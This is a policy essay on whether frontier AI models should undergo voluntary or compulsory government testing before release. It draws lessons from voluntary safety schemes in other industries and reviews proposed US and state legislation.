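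Developers' own tests also stop being useful quickly. In 2026 OpenAI introduced new tests to measure whether its models could speed up AI research. One of the older tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and another turned out to contain problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. If a law had required those tests by name, developers would have had to keep running them until lawmakers replaced them.

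But a law doesn't have to name the tests. *Article 92* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the AI Office the power to evaluate a model but doesn't list the questions evaluators must ask. Officials can replace a test that is no longer useful without changing the duty to provide access. The argument is strong against a law that requires a particular score on a particular benchmark, but much weaker against one that requires developers to submit their models to competent testers.

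Waiting also leaves society exposed while the evidence accumulates, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the other side of the dilemma. It can also leave officials to improvise, as they did with the ban on Anthropic's models.

### Cooperation and freedom from punishment

Voluntary testing involves both cooperation and freedom from punishment, which are easy to confuse. Cooperation is the time and effort a developer puts into helping testers. Freedom from punishment is the developer's confidence that what it reveals will not lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a ban. Separating the two makes it clearer what a legal duty would put at risk.

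| What testers want | What they need from the developer | What a law could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its reduced-safeguard versions and internal documents | Access to things that mostly exist already | Require access and fine refusal |
| Test versions built for a particular question, and frequent technical meetings | Engineers' time and initiative | Require a minimum, though it can't make engineers helpful |
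| Early warning of a failure that outsiders have not noticed | Confidence that reporting it is safe | Protect developers that report |
| A quick repair | A reason to put the repair ahead of other work | Set a deadline |

Cooperation mattered most in UK AISI's 2025 work. OpenAI built special test configurations in response to the results, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical periods. OpenAI argues that ongoing work of this kind can achieve more than a single test before release. A company that did only what a law required could hand over the same model and documents and answer every question correctly, but leave the testers to discover which parts of the system deserved attention. Testers would lose the company's guidance on where to look if a legal duty turned every request into a negotiation between lawyers.

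A legal duty to submit models could still leave room for such work. A developer that must submit its model has reason to help the testers understand it, especially if a misunderstanding could delay the launch. It could also continue to offer more than the law requires, as companies in many regulated industries do. It is uncertain whether AI developers would do so, because none is publicly known to have gone through a compulsory evaluation yet.

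Lawmakers can require companies to report failures and still protect them from punishment when they do, much as American aviation authorities waive some penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. A voluntary scheme can lack this protection. The jailbreak that led to the ban on Anthropic's models came from Amazon, so officials did not punish Anthropic for something it had shown CAISI. But as any developer that followed the events of June 2026 will know, no published rule prevents officials from using a CAISI finding to punish the company that cooperated.

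A government could offer such protection, promising not to fine a developer for reporting that its model can help make a biological weapon, and still forbid the model's release until the developer has dealt with the danger. Developers would still have a reason to keep quiet, because a blocked launch can cost far more than a fine. Voluntary testing avoids this conflict only because it lets the developer decide whether to release the model.

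## How voluntary submission has worked in other industries

Government agencies were asking companies to volunteer safety information long before they began testing AI models. Some of those schemes ran long enough to show who took part, what the agencies missed and how they responded. American schemes for nanomaterials, food ingredients and self-driving cars all had the selection problem that critics see in AI testing. The best evidence in favor of voluntary submission comes from aviation's confidential reporting systems.

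### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials contain particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometers, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. At that size a substance such as silver can behave differently, and in the 2000s regulators did not know whether it could also cause new kinds of harm. In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program to find out. The agency asked companies to submit, within six months, whatever they already knew about their materials' properties, uses and hazards. It also invited them to sponsor new tests.

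EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to recruit participants. By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). A single supplier, Strem Chemicals, accounts for about half of the materials on the agency's list, so the total overstates how broad participation was. Only four companies agreed to take part in new testing.

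To estimate what it had missed, EPA compared the submissions with two databases, one of nanomaterials for sale and one of consumer products advertised as containing them. It identified 91 chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form. Companies had submitted information on 28 of these and reported commercial production of only 15. A single chemical can be sold in many sizes and shapes, and when EPA counted each as a separate material, it estimated that companies had left about 90% of the nanomaterials on the market unreported.

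That estimate is rough because nobody had verified the databases' contents, some of the products fell outside the program, and EPA had to choose its own cutoff for which chemicals were commercially relevant. But the error would have to be very large for the program to have received submissions covering most of the market.

The submissions also contained little of the information EPA most needed. Companies described their materials and how they used them, but very few supplied studies of toxicity or of what happens to the materials in the environment. EPA had asked only for existing information in these submissions, and the companies may have had no such studies. The weak response to a separate request for new tests led EPA to conclude that most companies were not inclined to test voluntarily.

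EPA still called the program a success, with some justification. In less than a year it had obtained data it would not otherwise have had and found several companies that needed to file legally required notices or inquiries about their carbon nanomaterials. This supports the claim that voluntary access builds expertise, since officials can learn what to ask even from a scheme that misses most of the market. But such a scheme gives the public almost no assurance about the materials that companies did not report. A similar British scheme received 11 submissions in its first two years.

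In January 2017, nine years after the voluntary program began, EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report once on certain nanoscale materials they make or process.

### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

In the United States, companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell new food additives. In 1958 Congress exempted substances that experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS), with ingredients such as vinegar and flour in mind. FDA lets a company decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies, even a novel one, and sell it without telling the agency. Since 1998 FDA has also accepted voluntary notices in which companies explain their reasoning. If the explanation satisfies FDA, the agency replies that it has "no questions", which is an opinion and not an approval.

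By March 2025, FDA had filed 1,309 notices from companies, according to *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, its economic analysis of a proposed reform. Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have declared safe without a notice. A 2011 study estimated about 1,000 for human food, and FDA now assumes between 1,000 and 3,000 for human and animal food together. By FDA's figures, companies have notified it of between 30% and 57% of the ingredients they have declared safe. For its analysis, FDA had to assume that the ingredients it had never seen resembled the ones it had, which is wrong if companies avoid sending notices about ingredients with a weaker case for safety.

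The FDA may learn of a dangerous ingredient only after people fall ill. In 2022, almost 400 people reported illnesses after eating a frozen meal from Daily Harvest. The company traced the problem to tara flour, an ingredient the FDA had never reviewed. Two years later, the FDA concluded that tara flour did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

Companies can also withdraw a notice at any time before FDA answers it, even after the agency has started asking difficult questions. Of the 1,215 notices that were no longer pending by March 2025, 961 ended with a "no questions" letter and 23 with a finding that the company had not made its case. Companies withdrew the other 231. Of the notices that FDA ruled on, 98% passed, but the figure falls to 79% when withdrawn notices are included.

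A withdrawal does not prove that an ingredient is dangerous, because the company may only need time to gather more data and can file again later. But the law firm Haynes Boone notes in *Your Review and Input Is Needed* that companies often withdraw when FDA is not going to clear the ingredient. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained correspondence between FDA and companies and found that the agency's reviews often raised serious safety concerns, according to Food Safety News' *Report Identifies Chemicals Quietly Added to Food Under GRAS*. A company that withdrew could keep selling the ingredient.

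An AI developer can stop cooperating partway through a test, much as a company can withdraw a notice from FDA. But FDA keeps a public inventory of notices, so outsiders can count the withdrawals. CAISI publishes no list of the models it tests, so outsiders can't adjust its record for tests that developers abandoned.

Companies also choose who judges their ingredients before FDA sees them. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) examined 403 notices that FDA handled between 2015 and 2020. In 57% of them, the company relied on a panel of experts that it or its consultant had convened. In the rest, it relied on its own employee or a consultant's. Seven people held 46% of the 732 panel seats, and some often served together. In 2017, FDA published draft guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest, but none of the panels from the next three years followed it.

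Matouskova and colleagues inferred that experts who usually agree with companies get more work. They did not check whether the panels reached wrong conclusions. Neltner worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for stricter rules. A small pool of experts could partly reflect a shortage of qualified people, but a company that can choose its experts has little reason to pick one known for disagreeing with companies.

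On August 10, 2026, FDA proposed making notices compulsory for most GRAS ingredients. A company that withdrew its notice would no longer meet the requirement, according to Henderson's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (2026). But companies could still sell an ingredient before sending a notice and while FDA reviewed it. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) says that failure to notify would mainly affect how soon the agency looked at the ingredient. The proposal would therefore give FDA a much better list of ingredients, but companies still wouldn't need its approval before selling them.

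Consumer groups consider this too weak. Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) objects that the rule sets no clear deadline for notifying FDA about a new ingredient and argues that the agency could require review before sale. Industry may argue instead that the rule exceeds FDA's authority. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More* points out that FDA said in 2016 that it lacked express authority to require notices. The agency is taking comments until December 9, so the voluntary system remains in force.

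### Self-driving cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invites companies that develop automated vehicles to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 topics. The agency links to these documents from a public index but does not evaluate them.

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can investigate accidents but not regulate, criticized the voluntary approach after investigating the crash. By November 2019, 16 companies had filed self-assessments, while 62 held permits to test in California alone, according to Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019). FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* later reported 23 self-assessments and 66 permit holders. Most companies stayed out even though anyone could see who was missing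 from the index, so the unraveling that economic theory predicts did not happen.

Quality varied as much as participation. Ensar Becic of the NTSB described some self-assessments as detailed and technical and others as "marketing brochures". They have generally become fuller over time, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and check whether the safeguards described are adequate. Submission is still voluntary, however, and NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index now lists 26 companies.

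In June 2021, NHTSA instead ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The agency needed no new law because an existing statute already let it demand reports from manufacturers.

Before the order, NHTSA's timely information about such crashes was "limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers", according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Some reporting was already compulsory, but it missed many crashes. Manufacturers had to report a death only if someone alleged a defect, they reported only four times a year, and the reports did not identify vehicles with automated systems. A badly designed reporting requirement can therefore leave gaps as large as those in a voluntary scheme.

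The new order has gaps too. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data learns of more crashes and reports more, so it can look less safe than a rival whose cars transmit less. Companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so readers cannot calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee honesty either. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A company that left the same detail out of a voluntary self-assessment would not have broken any reporting rule.

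The order also offers some evidence on whether a legal duty to report ends informal cooperation. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, most companies contact the agency directly, outside the formal process, as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash. This was one reason the agency extended its reporting deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five in 2025. Companies may call early partly because they know they will have to file a report anyway, but the duty has evidently not stopped them from communicating informally.

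### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA never received the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

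Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details, then remove anything that could identify the person. They also send out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA generally may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The system has received about two million reports in total, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years.

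Airlines run their own version, the Aviation Safety Action Programs, which spread in the 1990s. An employee's report goes to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employee's union. They decide together what to do, such as giving a pilot extra training or changing a confusing procedure. This lets the airline fix its own problems quickly, while NASA can spot hazards that affect several airlines.

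Voluntary reporting has almost certainly made US airline flying safer, since investigators have traced specific fixes to specific reports, but nobody has measured how many lives it has saved. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government-industry body that draws on voluntary data, reported that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But cockpit warning systems, training and engines also improved over those years, and there was no comparison group without voluntary reporting, so the figure doesn't show how much reporting contributed.

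Agencies also have to use the reports they receive. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA was not getting the full benefit of the airlines' programs, partly because it could not analyze their reports for national trends. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that voluntary reports and the FAA's own data contained years of evidence of the danger. Between 2011 and 2024, a helicopter flying too close had set off a collision warning in an airliner there at least once a month. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route despite the reports.

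This voluntary reporting supplements compulsory certification. An airline cannot carry passengers without a certificate from the FAA, and a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for that purpose until the agency has approved the design. Pilots need licenses, and airlines must report accidents. In 2008, American Airlines and its pilots' union disagreed about discipline, and their reporting program lapsed for a time. The airline lost a valuable source of information, but inspections and licensing continued. However, if an AI developer withdraws from its agreement with CAISI, no routine federal test replaces the voluntary testing.

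Aviation therefore supports only part of the case for voluntary AI testing. It shows that people disclose far more when they do not fear punishment, and that this information is worth having. But voluntary disclosure has never replaced a legal duty in aviation, so the industry's experience is not evidence that it can.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on letting companies choose their own testers comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. The state requires factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

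For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants, selected at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned to some of the plants without warning to repeat the measurements, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

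Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining.

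The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions varied among plants). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Plants had reason to act on the more honest reports because the regulator could fine them or shut them down.

The gap between 7% and 59% is the finding most relevant to choice. These audits were compulsory, yet the results were still almost worthless when factories picked and paid their auditors. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from ending that choice, because the researchers changed the assignment, the pay and the back-checks together. Back-checks alone might have made auditors more honest, even if they still depended on the factory for next year's work.

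The result applies most closely to the private auditors that AI companies promised to hire under the White House accord of September 2026. CAISI and UK AISI are in a better position, because developers do not pay their testers' salaries and cannot replace them with more lenient government testers. But a developer can refuse further testing, and nobody routinely repeats their tests to check the results.

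### When voluntary schemes work, and how AI differs

Voluntary reporting worked best in aviation, where people who reported got something valuable in return and a compulsory system caught much of what they left out. Pilots were also seldom the only ones who knew about their mistakes. A copilot, a controller or a flight recorder might reveal them, so reporting first was safer than staying silent.

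| Scheme | What those who reported gained | Legal requirements underneath | Who else might reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials program | Goodwill | Notices for new chemicals, but not for new forms of old ones | Almost nobody |
| GRAS notices | A letter that reassures customers | Approval for additives that are not GRAS | Doctors and customers, after people fall ill |
| Self-assessments for automated vehicles | Publicity | Recalls of defective vehicles | Police and witnesses, after a crash |
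| Confidential aviation reports | Protection from many penalties | Certificates, licenses and accident reports | Colleagues, controllers and flight recorders |
| CAISI's testing of AI models | Expert help | No federal duty to submit a model | Researchers and users, mostly after release |

Participation also depends on how much work or money it requires. Many pilots reported near misses, which can take half an hour, but only four companies agreed when EPA asked them to pay for toxicity tests of nanomaterials. AI developers that hand over a model and assign engineers to help the testers are contributing something closer to what EPA requested, so they have cooperated more than the nanomaterials example would suggest.

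One explanation is that few companies build the most capable models. EPA had to search for manufacturers it had never heard of, while CAISI can easily contact every leading American developer. With so few companies, each absence also matters more. If one airline's pilots stop reporting, NASA still learns about most hazards from everyone else, but if one of six leading developers stays out, the government may learn nothing about some of the most capable models. Anonymity is also harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but rivals could probably guess which of six developers had reported an unusual failure in an unreleased model.

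AI products also change much faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one near miss can protect passengers for years. Leading AI developers replace their models every few months. Some of what testers learn, such as a technique for getting past safeguards, still applies to later models, but a clean result is for a model that many customers will soon stop using.

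Aviation also differs from AI in who is at risk. A pilot who reports a confusing approach may be flying it again next week, and an airline that crashes a plane loses passengers, crew and customers. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the developer, which may bear only a small part of the harm. Even a developer that cares a great deal about those people can have less to gain from reporting a danger than a pilot does. Aviation also learned from many near misses. AI developers and testers can study failed attacks and jailbreaks in a similar way, but a dangerous ability that nobody noticed might cause a disaster without a near miss first.

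## Rules that would make the assurance stronger

Developers can pick the models likely to test well because they decide what to submit after learning something about each one. They could give up that choice by promising in advance to submit every model above a stated threshold, including models meant only for internal use. CAISI could add this promise to its existing agreements. In the earlier worked example, raising coverage from half of the dangerous models to all of them doubled the share that testing stopped, from 30% to 60%.

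The promise depends on the threshold that decides which models it covers. The version of the FRONTIER Act that members of the House introduced in July 2026 applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. That total included later substantial modifications as well as the original training run, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer knows this number early and cannot lower it by making the model score poorly on tests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use computing power as a stand-in for capability because they often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. The argument depends on capability continuing to follow computing power, and Belfield accepts that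 major improvements in algorithms would weaken it. A developer that got the same hacking ability from a tenth of the computing could stay below the threshold.

A threshold based on ability, like the one in the executive order, avoids this problem, but someone has to measure the model first. Developers could promise to submit any model that crosses either threshold, using their own tests for the ability threshold. This would sometimes waste testers' time on harmless models, but it would make it harder for developers to argue that a dangerous model did not have to be submitted.

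A public list of tested models would let outsiders check the promise if it also named the released models that the government did not test and explained why. A model might have fallen below the threshold, the developer might not have offered it, or the testers might have had no time. These reasons would let customers treat a missing test as evidence, since readers might otherwise blame a developer for a test that the agency had no time to run. A government that depends on developers' goodwill might hesitate to publish such a list, although it needs no permission to name products already on sale.

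Neither the promise nor the list would reveal a model that a company kept secret. Belfield proposes that companies notify the government before they start a frontier training run, and that auditors of the largest data centers get anonymized reports on how heavily the chips are running. Officials could then notice a large unreported training run. These requirements would burden companies much more than a promise about finished models, and they would need a statute.

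### Matching the tested version to the released one

The testers could record a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the model they examined, and the developer could publish the hash of the model it released. Matching hashes would show that the two files are identical. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the whole file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Publishing the hashes would not reveal the weights.

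Customers of a closed model cannot compute the fingerprint because they do not have the model file. Someone they trust would have to compute it on the developer's computers and confirm that the developer uses the same file to answer customers' questions. Compressing a model to cut running costs changes the fingerprint, even if the model behaves almost identically. Adding a tool or weakening a filter does not change it, so the record should also list the safeguards, the tools and the highest reasoning setting used in the test.

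The developer and the government should agree in advance on which differences between the tested and released versions require a retest. Reasonable triggers include further training, a higher reasoning setting, new tools and weaker safeguards. The testers know which earlier results were close to worrying, so they should choose which tests to repeat. At present, Meta and OpenAI make that choice for variants of their models. A short retest should be enough for most updates, though developers would have to tell the government about many changes they can now make privately.

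Charnock and colleagues also recommend that outside evaluators keep stable access to a model after newer versions replace it. Other evaluators could then repeat earlier tests, and developers would find it harder to report only their best runs. Storing old models and running them on request would cost money, so a scheme could reserve this access for models that had raised serious concerns.

### A minimum test period

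The executive order limits the government's early access to 30 days. To protect the testers' time, a rule would have to set a minimum, such as the 20 business days in the EU's code. The period should start when the testers have working access to the version they need, and the testers could let the developer launch sooner if they finished early. The launch would usually be delayed by less than the full period, because developers could run their own final tests during the same weeks.

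With a four-week minimum, about two models would be under test at any time if releases continued at their recent pace. A well-staffed office could manage that, but it would be a heavy load for one as small as CAISI.

The rule must also specify what happens when testers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed federal framework, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test, so a government that disliked the rule could defeat it by cutting the office's budget. But without a deadline, an agency could keep a product off the market by never finishing its tests. Allowing one extension, for a published reason, would limit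 both problems.

### Making developers answer the findings

A developer could agree to publish a short reply to every finding the testers considered serious, saying whether it had fixed the problem, reduced it or released the model anyway, and why. It could withhold technical details until they were no longer useful to attackers. OpenAI came close to this when it chose to publish UK AISI's warning about GPT-5.6. Lawyers might make the replies vague, for fear that someone suing the company would quote them. The testers could discourage this by saying publicly whether they considered each reply adequate.

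A developer could publish a frank reply explaining why it was launching a dangerous model and still launch it. To prevent that, the government needs a power to delay launches, and the ban on Anthropic's models showed the trouble with using export law for this purpose. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner accepts that the president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. He would combine that power with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision.

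### What needs a contract or a law

| Weak point | By agreement | As a condition of government purchases | By statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Advance promise to submit models; public list | Agencies buy only from developers that keep the promise | Duty to submit, including models for internal use |
| Version | Fingerprint, record of settings and triggers for retests | Seller certifies that the delivered version matches the tested one | Penalties for a false match |
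| Time | Target of 20 business days | Agency waits for the test before buying | Minimum period before release |
| Action | Published reply to each serious finding | Agency refuses a model with a serious unfixed flaw | Temporary power to delay release |

A purchasing rule has more force than a promise because a company that breaks it loses sales. The US government already has something similar in FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. But a purchasing rule would apply only to companies that want government business, and would have little effect on a model a company kept for its own research. Officials could also use it to punish a company they disliked, a real concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Public conditions that applied equally to every seller would make such punishment harder.

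### Grading tests by how much they can show

A clean result after a week of questions can look the same in a press release as one after a year of inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, so a company could do badly in a demanding audit.

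The proposal concerns audits of whole companies by outside organizations, but government testers could label their work in the same way. UK AISI's short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would presumably rank low, however good the testers were. Auditing a whole company can uncover problems that a test of one model would miss, such as careless handling of models that only employees use.

Deeper scrutiny is expensive, so it makes sense to save it for the most important decisions. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large gains in capability, and white-box access for even larger gains or when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

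Labels like these would be immediately useful for the audits that AI companies promised under the White House accord. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Besides the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors, the signatories have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan reports. Readers will learn little from an announcement that a company has hired an auditor unless they know how much the auditor may see.

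They also need to know who chose the auditor. The companies could adopt the reforms from the Gujarat experiment (random assignment, central payment and back-checks). But few people are qualified to audit AI developers, so random assignment could give a company an auditor who knows little about its systems.

### Federally funded assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes another way to avoid having developers pay. Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the government could catch a mistake.

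Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These centers do long-term research for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP.

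Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The plan could make the government's decisions more reliable. It would not improve coverage, because developers would still choose whether to ask for an assessment. The extra step could also use up some of the 30 days. The centers would be less independent of the government than of developers. The Pentagon sponsors the centers and includes the NSA, so a center that kept finding fault with the NSA's threshold would be criticizing part of its sponsor.

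Liu also recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early. Conner says that without public rules, an administration could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee.

### Bills that would write CAISI into law

The mildest federal proposal, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, would keep testing voluntary and give the testers a firmer legal basis. It would establish CAISI as an office by law and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, incorporated the bill's text in June. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the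 larger draft as giving CAISI a leading role in developing standards.

Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish and perhaps easier to fund. It would not make the office independent, because the secretary would still choose the director. Developers would also still decide which models and versions to submit and what to do about the findings.

Neither proposal appears to have become law. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the larger draft's provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is numbered H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September 17, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

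### The three stronger bills

By December, three stricter proposals were before Congress, but none had become law. Trahan had released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. On December 2, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and the next day Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act.

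*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how they treat the weak points of voluntary testing.

| Proposal | Coverage | Version and time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations of advanced models | Private verifiers do the checking | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
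| MONITOR Act | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Private verifiers do the checking | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Models for internal use as well as release | Government evaluators work inside companies and test before use | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to broaden testing coverage and track changes between versions. Evaluators inside a company could see a model before employees used it, and would have a better chance of noticing when it changed. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. However, Hashim and colleagues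 note that most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months. If OpenAI kept releasing models 77 days apart, as it did with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it would release about seven more in that time.

The other two bills rely on private verifiers, so the assurance they provide depends heavily on who chooses and pays those verifiers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers by arguing that adequate tests do not exist yet and somebody has to develop them quickly. That is a good reason to fund several teams, but it does not justify letting developers choose among them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

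Schiff has been interested in outside scrutiny since at least September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the senator praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law to extend the idea to every company.

Other proposals deal with parts of the problem:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to take part before releasing a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
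- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). That would make it easier to act on a finding after release.
- A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

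### What the states require

State laws mostly require disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are their plans for managing serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

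These laws do not give government testers a copy of a model before release. They help mainly with action, because outsiders can hold a company to its published plan, and Illinois's audits may show whether the company followed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, so the definition might not cover many smaller attacks that add up to the same harm.

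None of the three leading federal bills would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

### Objections to stronger rules

A legal minimum test period would delay every developer, whereas a voluntary one would put the companies that agreed to it at a disadvantage by delaying only them. Foreign developers could still gain an advantage abroad, but a law could require them to meet the same conditions before selling closed models in the United States. The law would be much less effective for open-weight models that people can download from other countries.

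Lack of capacity is a more serious objection, because requiring developers to submit models achieves little if nobody has time to test them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory testing, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic work. On the Associated Press's lower figure, matching UK AISI's budget would cost roughly $80 million a year. If six developers split that equally, each would pay about $13 million, a modest sum for companies of their size. Congress should set the fee by law, so that no developer could threaten to withhold it after a bad result. Even with the money, hiring qualified staff would take time, which is a reason to phase in the requirement, starting with the most capable models.

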